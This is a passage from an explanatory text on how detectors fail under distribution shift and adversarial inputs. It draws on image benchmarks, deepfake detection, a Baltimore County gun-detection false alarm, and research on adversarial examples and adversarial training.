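Engineers usually measure a detector's accuracy on examples they set aside before training. Like the barn classifier's 99%, that score applies only to inputs similar to the training data.

A detector that is wrong about every clarinet and right about everything else would score 99.9% on a held-out test set where one image in 1,000 shows a clarinet. In a band room where 30% of images show one, its accuracy would be 70%. In general, if the inputs a detector gets wrong make up a share *ε* of the test set and *δ* of the images in use, its accuracy is 1 − *ε* on the test and 1 − *δ* in use, and the test does not measure *δ*.

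A test set may not contain the look-alike that causes errors. If one image in 10,000 shows a clarinet, 1,000 held-out images have a 90% chance of including none. A much larger test set would include a few, but they would hardly affect the average. An engineer would therefore have to look at individual errors to notice them.

### Tests that change the images

Researchers have built several kinds of benchmark, or standard test, to measure what happens when the images change. Many use the categories of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that the texture-biased networks were trained on.

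The mildest test is to collect new data in the same way as the original data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Networks that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, by an even larger margin, which suggests that years of tuning on the old set had not inflated their scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

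Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of this difficulty to a statistical mistake. To match the two sets, Recht's group had asked several people whether each image showed the object in its label, then selected new images with the same level of agreement as the old ones. But a few people's answers give only a rough estimate, and an image from a poor pool that happens to get high agreement is probably worse than it seems. The new set therefore differed from the old one by accident, despite the attempt to match them. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

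ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, contains copies of the original test photographs damaged in 15 ways, each at five strengths. The damage falls into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each photograph is otherwise unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from the damage. Ewert's experiments with strips of card had the same advantage.

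To build the ObjectNet test set, Andrei Barbu and colleagues asked workers to photograph household objects in their homes, and varied the instructions on how to turn each object, where to stand and which room to use. A chair might lie on its back on a bed. Networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. Some of that loss arose because the photographs often contained several objects. Ali Borji later found that networks did better when he cropped the image to the intended one.

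WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, uses shifts that occur in practice. One task is to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes, with training images from three hospitals and test images from another. The standard network averaged about 93% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals and 70% on images from the new hospital. Other tasks use wildlife cameras in new places and satellite photographs from later years. These tests give a buyer a better idea of what to expect than ImageNet-C does, but they can't separate the causes of a drop in accuracy, since a new hospital may have different stains, scanners and patients.

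In most of these benchmarks, every image belongs to a category the network has learned, and the network has to choose the right one. They therefore measure how often it confuses known categories. Most objects that a gun detector scans belong to no category it was trained on, and a score on ObjectNet doesn't measure how often those objects will cause a false alarm.

### Accuracy on the line

No one can test a model under every possible shift, but its accuracy on data like its training data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models and found a strong correlation between the two accuracies on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), and on satellite and wildlife camera images. The correlation held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

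Models usually lose accuracy when conditions differ from their training data, but those that are more accurate under the training conditions are usually also more accurate under the new ones. On a graph of accuracy before the shift against accuracy after it, the models fall close to a line if both axes are stretched so that, for example, going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%. This line usually lies below the one that marks equal accuracy under both conditions.

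A simple case shows where such a line could come from:

1. A detector adds up its measurements into a score, and responds if the score is above zero. Scores for targets and non-targets are normally distributed, with averages equally far above and below zero.
2. Let *z* be that distance divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The detector's accuracy is then the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. For *z* = 1 this is 84%, and for *z* = 2 it is 98%.
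3. Suppose that in a new place every measurement varies twice as widely around the same averages. Then *z* halves for every detector.
4. Plotting the new *z* against the old one gives a straight line with a slope of one half.

The argument fails if the shift affects some measurements more than others. Miller and colleagues propose a theory in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the spread of the data. In the invented example below, a detector can use an object's shape, its background or both. In the training conditions, the averages for shape are 1 standard deviation from zero and those for background are 2. The last two columns show the detector's accuracy after each kind of shift.

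| What the detector uses | Home | Both vary twice as widely | Background varies eight times as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| Background only | 98% | 84% | 60% |
| Both equally | 98% | 86% | 65% |
| The best mixture at home | 99% | 87% | 62% |

The detectors' ranking by accuracy stays the same after the first shift. After the second, the detector that was least accurate under the training conditions is the most accurate by a wide margin, so accuracy under those conditions would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector.

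However, Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data for some of the artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tumour images in WILDS. Damien Teney and colleagues later showed that the correlation can be negative on real data, with models that are more accurate on familiar data doing worse on new data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this because of which models they compared. If nearly all the models come from standard training, few of them will ignore the background and lose some accuracy on familiar data as a result.

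The line is also less useful for choosing between good models than for telling good ones from bad. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs but quite different accuracy on pixelated ones. A correlation across models that range from poor to excellent can be very strong even when models with the same score on ordinary data differ this much under new conditions.

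### Has a web-trained model seen it all before?

Some models do much better on new kinds of data than their accuracy on the original test would predict. In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs collected from the web. One version identified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, matching ResNet-101, a standard network trained on those labels. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%.

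One explanation is that CLIP learned rules that work on unfamiliar images. The other is that the web contains so many odd photographs that these images weren't unfamiliar. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the second explanation undermines most existing tests. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images that many such models train on, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather and digital effects of ImageNet-C. A network trained on the web has therefore already seen the kind of blur that was new to networks trained only on ImageNet.

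LAION-C uses six new distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others add geometric shapes, glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. By a common measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40. The models also performed worse on the new images, but that is weaker evidence that the images differ from LAION, because the distortions may simply have destroyed the objects.

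Li and colleagues checked for this by further training a large web-trained network on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
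| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Enough of each object evidently remained for a network to identify it by some cue. The table also supports their criticism of older benchmarks. A network trained on a distortion can score far higher on it than one that wasn't, even when the two score nearly the same on clean photographs. So a high score on ImageNet-C could come from general ability or from training on its distortions, and we can't tell which without knowing the training data.

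Web-trained models do more than repeat what they have seen. Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people on six distortions. On each one, the best model did about as well as the best person, or better, though picking the best from 58 models and only 19 people favours the models somewhat. The researchers conclude that the best models have made real progress with unexpected inputs.

Experiments that remove images from the training data test this more directly, with mixed results. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION images that most resembled the standard test images and retrained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close copies of the test images can't explain most of its success. In 2024, the same group trained CLIP on natural photographs alone, leaving out drawings, sculptures and other renditions. They found that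 a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions comes from having renditions in its training data. Web-trained models seem to generalise well to new examples of a familiar style but much less well to a new style.

The newest models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and developers have released several generations since. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the corruptions of the older ImageNet-C test to models that answer questions about images, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measures how many percentage points such models lose when the images are altered. If Li and colleagues are right, a small loss under blur or fog mainly shows that a model can handle kinds of damage it has often encountered, which is still useful to know for someone who will use it in fog.

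### Deepfakes in circulation

Web-scale training data can't include what doesn't exist yet. New software for making deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings that pass for real ones) keeps appearing, so a deepfake detector's training data soon go out of date. Real recordings, the non-targets, change as well. If phones begin to smooth the skin in ordinary videos, smooth skin becomes a weaker sign of a fake, which is a concept shift for any detector that relies on it.

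A deepfake detection competition that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020 gave an early measure of the problem. The best entry on the public test set, whose videos came from the same source as the training videos, scored about 83%. The winning entry, which had ranked fourth on the public set, scored about 65% on a hidden set that also included videos from the web. Guessing would have scored about 50% on the hidden set.

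*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested later detectors on material that people encountered in 2024. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of the leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. If these are proportional drops, a video detector with an earlier AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

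This material is probably harder than the average online video. It came from social media and from users of a deepfake detection platform, and people don't usually submit a recording for checking unless something makes them doubt it. Such a sample will include well-made fakes and genuine recordings that look fake. The infection test did worse for the same reason once its evaluation included patients who weren't obviously ill or well. A newsroom that checks only suspicious clips should expect results like those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, but a website that scans every upload might do better on average.

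The researchers also trained detectors further on part of the new material. These detectors and commercial ones did better than the unmodified detectors, but neither group was as accurate as forensic analysts. The improvement from further training suggests that the fakes still contained cues detectors could learn. But this improvement was on fakes from 2024, and accuracy could drop again with the next generation of software. We also can't tell how much of the original drop came from new software, languages other than English or the compression that websites apply, because all three changed together.

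### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

For a school's gun detector, most of the shift comes from ordinary objects. When the Omnilert system flagged Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025, several people checked the alert before the police arrived. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued the alert.
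- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived.

According to ABC 17 News, the police department said that officers had responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon" and found after a search that the person was unarmed. By this account, the officers were acting on what the school had told them.

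The school system defended the software and blamed the way staff had handled the alert. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* quotes the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, as saying "the program did what it was supposed to do", which was to alert people who would then look at the image. A spokesperson said the principal had not realised that colleagues had cancelled the alert. The state inspector general's report supports this. The Banner, citing the report, adds that someone who enlarges the image on a phone can easily overlook the text message announcing the cancellation.

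Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that the system had "operated as designed". In Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, its spokesperson cited the lighting, the colours of the packet and "the way it was being held" as causes. Citing the way the packet was held brings the company closer to the inspector general's explanation. Neither account included a test. An engineer could find out whether the grip mattered by photographing the packet in different grips, and other objects in the same grip, to see which images the software flags.

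Four students who had been there sued the county, the school board, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, their complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's own staff approved the image before sending it on. No court has ruled on these claims yet. In a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*), the company apologised to the students and said its system sends anything that *could* be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome.

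"Operated as designed" is therefore true if the target is anything that could be a gun, just as the shark was right if its target was an electric field. But the students depended on the reliability of the whole chain, from the camera to the patrol car. The software and the company's reviewer, if the complaint is accurate, both identified the packet as a gun. The school's reviewers correctly decided that it wasn't one, but their decision did not reach the people who acted.

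### What one incident can establish

A single false alarm proves that a kind of mistake is possible, but not how often it happens. The public learns mainly of false alarms that bring police to a school. At least one more occurred in the county weeks later, when officers searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert warning and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

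The only published figure comes from the inspector general, who reported that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* treats the other 99% as false positives, which overlooks any alerts that correctly detected guards' pistols and so required no call. The students' lawyer, who represents one side in a lawsuit, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would add up to thousands over two years.

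If the figure of 12 false alarms a day across 9,500 cameras is right, the false-alarm rate per image is tiny. Each camera would produce about one false alarm every two years. If each supplied one image a second for 10 hours a day, the software would examine 342 million images a day and be wrong about one in 28 million. But if a gun came into view of one of the cameras once a month and the software always caught it, only about one alert in 360 would be real. When nearly all alerts are false, people are more likely to overlook a cancellation or a real gun.

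The 90% rating is very unlikely to have meant a 90% chance of a gun. If it had, nine in ten alerts with that rating should have shown one. We don't know the ratings of the other alerts, but very few of them needed the police. The rating may have been accurate for training images in which guns were common, as in the example of label shift.

Several other figures remain unpublished, including the exact number of alerts, what objects caused them, how many images the software examined and its error rates for people of different skin colours. The inspector general found no bias because, according to The Banner, the software looks at objects and takes no account of race. Ignoring race doesn't guarantee equal error rates. For example, a dark phone may stand out less against a dark hand in poor light, and the software might then make more mistakes, or fewer. Allen's grandfather still believes that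 race played a part. A test with the same objects in different people's hands could provide evidence either way.

The most important missing figure is the hit rate. Omnilert's software raised no alarm in the Nashville shooting, and a survivor is suing the company over it, but a single miss or false alarm isn't enough to calculate a rate. The hit rate is also missing from the records of Baltimore City, a separate district from the county. Its high schools use walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, which also sells them to stadiums, where few visitors carry laptops. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 14,000 students pass through the scanners each morning and about 30% of them, or about 4,200, set off an alert, nearly always with a laptop, a can or a drink container. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year, and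 one BB gun in the current one.

A school official suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. The figures are consistent with that, but they would be the same if students had never brought weapons, or if the scanners had missed the weapons they brought. A US regulator has alleged that Evolv's scanners did miss weapons in schools. Measuring the hit rate with real weapons brought by students would take too long, and people could die in the meantime. A district could instead have staff carry realistic replicas past its cameras or through its scanners on ordinary days. If 300 trials produced no misses, the district could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1% for similar replicas carried in the same ways.

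## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make a detector respond wrongly. A trial with replica guns can show how often a school's software misses a gun carried in an ordinary way, but a person trying to defeat the software would look for any way of carrying a gun that it misses, however unusual. The nearest natural equivalent is the hoverfly, which predators mistake for a wasp, although its resemblance evolved by natural selection and nobody chose it.

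### The worst case within a permitted set

An adversary who could change an image completely could always succeed, by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers therefore limit the changes allowed. A digital colour photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each usually at one of 256 levels. A common rule lets the adversary change each number by at most *ε*, such as 8/255 of the full range, or eight levels. Another limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can make a few large changes or many small ones.

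Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change, so an image counts as an error if one change causes a wrong label.

Random changes to inputs are much less demanding for a detector than changes chosen by an adversary. Suppose one in a million permitted versions of each photograph fools a classifier. If camera noise picks a version at random, the classifier is right 99.9999% of the time, but if an adversary can find the bad version, the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. The share of look-alikes in the false-alarm formula then no longer depends on the surroundings, because the adversary can raise it to 100%.

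Ordinary image classifiers generally do very badly on adversarial inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a normally trained network that labels 94.78% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% when an attacker can change each pixel's color values by up to 8/255 of their full range.

### How tiny changes add up

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small to see could make a network mislabel a photograph. Many people suspected that networks were too complicated. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they are too simple, because they behave too much like a weighted sum. The argument starts with a classifier that is nothing more than a weighted sum:

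1. The classifier multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. A high score means "yes".
2. Changing each input by *η*ᵢ changes the score by the sum of all the *w*ᵢ*η*ᵢ.
3. If no input may move by more than *ε*, the score rises most when every input moves by the full *ε*, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Every product is then positive, so they add up to *εmn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.
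5. If the inputs move up or down at random instead, most of the products cancel. With weights of equal size, the score typically changes by only *εm*√*n*.

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of these values, each weight has a size of 0.01, and each value changes by 1/255, a single level. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size typically move it by about 0.015, 388 times less.

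If the score is the logarithm of the odds, an aligned change of 5.9 can raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to 95%, while the random change would raise it to about 5.1%. Testing this classifier with noisy photographs would therefore not reveal the weakness.

In the example, the weights stay at 0.01 however many inputs there are. If a classifier with ten times as many inputs had weights a tenth as large, the aligned change would have the same effect as before. So a large number of inputs makes the problem possible but doesn't guarantee it.

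Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. They then attacked deeper networks by treating them as linear and using the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each input. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

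The linear account also explains why a change that fools one network often fools another, since networks that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but disputed it. Later measurements also went against it. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so researchers can count how many pieces a path between two images crosses. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules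 out the simplest version of the explanation. But if the pieces have similar slopes, the network's output can still change almost linearly along the path, so the count alone doesn't show that the adding-up argument is wrong.

### Images that mean nothing to people

An adversary can fool a network without starting from a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images with a program that altered an image at random and kept the result if a network gave it a higher confidence score for some label than any earlier image had received. Within 50 rounds, a network trained on handwritten digits classified patterns resembling television static as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

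A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was about 22%, although it assigned an image to each of 45 categories with at least 99% confidence. When the images came from a program that draws regular shapes and repeated patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of these patterns contained a few features of the object the network classified them as. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Some patterns repeated a feature many times, and removing the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. The patterns resemble the supernormal stimuli Tinbergen used with gull chicks, in which a few features of the bird were exaggerated and the rest were left out.

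One explanation is that a classifier only has to learn boundaries between its categories. It labels anything on the "baseball" side of every boundary a baseball, however far it lies from the baseballs in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one digit classifier gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98% of random noise images.

Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining networks with an added category for fooling images. With digits, this failed even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining on them. With ImageNet, median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 *recognisable* pictures from the same kind of drawing program into the new category. It had apparently learned the shortcut of detecting the program's style, and an adversary could switch to another style.

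Some images fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, although the two networks have different designs. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would match 0.1% of the time.

### Stickers and printed objects

A person who wants to fool a camera usually can't edit its images, so they have to change the scene. The change must work from several distances and angles and in different light, and it is often easy to see. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues printed a colourful patch that made a classifier label a banana beside it as a toaster. The patch worked because the classifier gives each image one main label, and the patch contained stronger evidence for "toaster" than the banana did for "banana".

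In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car. People might take the stickers for ordinary vandalism. That same year, Anish Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. They chose its colours by averaging over many simulated viewpoints, so that the effect would not depend much on any single view.

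These demonstrations prove that such objects can exist, but they don't establish how often anyone uses them or whether they would fool a system that tracks a sign over many frames and compares it with a map. The crisp packet at Kenwood High School was not adversarial, because nobody chose it to fool the software.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the average error *L* small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the error small even after the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

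minimise over *θ* the average of [ maximum over permitted *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For fixed weights, the adversary picks the change that raises the error most on image *x* with correct label *y*. The outer part then picks the weights for which these worst errors are smallest on average. Engineers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate it:

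1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, find the direction in which changing the inputs raises the error fastest, and take a small step that way.
3. If the result is outside the permitted set, move it back to the nearest permitted image. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Keep the original label, and adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered images.
5. Go on to the next batch. The weights have changed, so the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

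Training with ten search steps runs the network about 11 times for each image instead of once, so it takes roughly 11 times as much computation. Training with one step takes much less. In a copy of RobustBench's table from late 2020, a one-step method had a robust accuracy of 43.2%, while the best-known multi-step method, from 2018, had 44.0% with a larger network.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with adversarial digits reduced a network's error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network was still 81.4% confident on average when it misclassified an adversarial digit.

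An invented example shows how this training can lower ordinary accuracy. A detector has one strong measurement, either +1 or −1, that agrees with the correct label 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak measurements, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. One weak measurement is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary may change every measurement by 0.06.

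| What the detector uses | No change | Random changes of ±0.06 | Worst changes of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong measurement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The average of the weak ones | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Ordinary training favours the weak measurements because they give fewer errors on the training data. Adversarial training favours the strong one instead, which lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. Each method gives the better detector for the conditions it assumes, so neither choice is a fault in the training.

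### Do adversarial changes use real features?

The weak measurements in this example are real evidence about the label, even though an adversary can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain many such cues. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, where *x* is the image and *y* is its label, +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after the worst permitted change to each image. The average of the weak measurements is useful but not robustly useful, because the worst change moves the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) from 0.03 to −0.03.

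To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues created a set of photographs with labels that look wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.
2. They made a small change to each training photograph so that the network gave it a different category. A dog still looked like a dog, but the network called it a frog.
3. They relabelled the photograph with that category, "frog".
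4. They trained a new network on the relabelled photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real frogs. The researchers picked the new categories either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a frog", and repeated the test on a simplified version of ImageNet.

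| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New category picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New category fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible dogs would call dogs frogs and mislabel ordinary photographs. The network labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, so it must have learned mostly from the faint changes.

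#### Leaks and copies

A small change can also strengthen a cue that people use. If making a dog look like a frog turns the picture slightly greener, the new network could learn from many such pictures to associate green with frogs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this with a simple classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. Trained on the randomly relabelled photographs, it scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so part of the new network's 63.3% probably came from such cues. Trained on the photographs relabelled by a fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The lower of the new network's two CIFAR-10 results is therefore the better evidence.

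Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one through its mistakes, and he showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled data in other settings. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that copying features is what they had in mind. A copy that labels new photographs correctly must have copied something that predicts their labels. This seems right to me, though on this account the experiment reveals only the features one particular network happened to use.

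#### Changes with nothing to learn from

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced changes to images that fooled one network but not ten others with the same design and training data. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to shift the labels. The last column counts an answer as correct if it matches the shifted label, so a network that labels dogs as frogs scores well.

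| Type of change | Also fools a new network | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Specific to one network | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the second type of change learned only from what people can see. Such changes contain no useful feature, so they exploit accidental flaws in one network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that *all* adversarial inputs use real features. They claim that a network with every such flaw repaired would still be vulnerable as long as it relies on fragile cues that predict the label.

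Later work suggests that both types are common. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared how four similar networks responded to each image before and after it was altered to fool a fifth. If the four also changed their answers, the attack had probably altered a feature of the data, and if they didn't, it had exploited an accident in the fifth network. Very small changes to an image often exploited accidents, while larger ones mostly altered features.

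Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the altered images. Those from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time, compared with 4% for those specific to one network, 86% of which went back to the correct label. Shifting the camera slightly might therefore stop the network-specific images but do little against a standard attack.

A later replication weakened another part of the original evidence. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from features that a robust network used, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and allowed changes of 8/255, the classifier's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust data still contained fragile features.

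### Geometry, limited data and artefacts

One early idea was that adversarial images sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, as fractions are scattered along the number line. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), this idea lost support when researchers found that adversarial images fill whole regions. This makes them easier to find than isolated points would be.

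Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the angle of the boundary between two categories. A boundary can separate all the training images correctly and still be tilted so that it passes close to them. A small change to an image can then move it across the boundary and change the answer, even though the image is still far from a typical image of the other category.

Ilyas and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on a mismatch between how much the data vary and how much an adversary may change them. In the invented example, the average of the weak measurements is 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. The gap is six times the average's standard deviation, so the two groups are far apart relative to the variation in the data. Yet an adversary who may change each measurement by 0.06 can shift the average from one group's value to the other's. For a simplified problem with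 two bell-shaped groups, the researchers proved that this mismatch causes the vulnerability, and that the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

Limited and faulty data can make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs even without fragile features. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images that were nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can resist any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. But once it learned to reproduce almost every training label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 fooled it on nearly every test image. A network that answers "black" for a mislabelled white image and "white" for its neighbours has to change its answer over a very short distance. More accurate labels or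 stopping training earlier would help here, but neither would remove fragile cues from photographs.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether the features in the relabelling experiment are suitable objects of scientific study or artefacts of how networks process images. A feature can be both. A lens flare is an artefact of the camera, yet it reliably shows that a bright light is near. Whether we should use such an artefact depends on whether we understand when it will appear.

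Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile features are useful across different learning methods. They used several methods to train networks on images that contained only fragile features. With ordinary labelled training on small ImageNet photographs, the networks kept about 65% of the accuracy they reached on full images. With a method that learns without labels by removing noise from images, they kept about 14%. Networks trained on robust features kept 88% and 86% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

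I think this is a reason not to call the features general knowledge about the objects, but it doesn't show that they fail to predict labels. A method that learns by repairing pictures may gain little from preserving a faint pattern, even one that always accompanies frogs. Photographing new frogs with other cameras would test Buckner's question more directly, by showing whether the pattern still predicts the label. If it didn't, the pattern would be an artefact of how people collected or compressed the original photographs.

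### Robust accuracy and its price

In late 2020, the leading network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table had a robust accuracy of 65.9%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best network had reached 75.3% by July 2026, with an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images. That network still misclassifies about one in four photographs under known attacks, even though the permitted changes are small and there are only ten familiar categories. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted date from 2018 to 2024, so progress on this test seems to have slowed.

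Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on ordinary inputs without giving the accuracy of a normally trained network for comparison. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. The last column gives the average difference from a normally trained network of the same design, where he could find one.

| Test and largest change | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference from same design |
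|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The difference in the CIFAR-100 row is based on only ten models. Some robust models also learned from extra images, which may hide part of the accuracy lost in making them robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered photographs, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network, though the two also differ in design. It would therefore be the worse classifier for an owner who expects no adversary.

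Larger networks and more training images have raised robust accuracy, but they require increasing amounts of computation. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues projected from such trends that this accuracy would level off near 90% on the main CIFAR-10 test, even with far more computing power, partly because some changes the test permits make the small photographs ambiguous to people too.

### Why many defences failed

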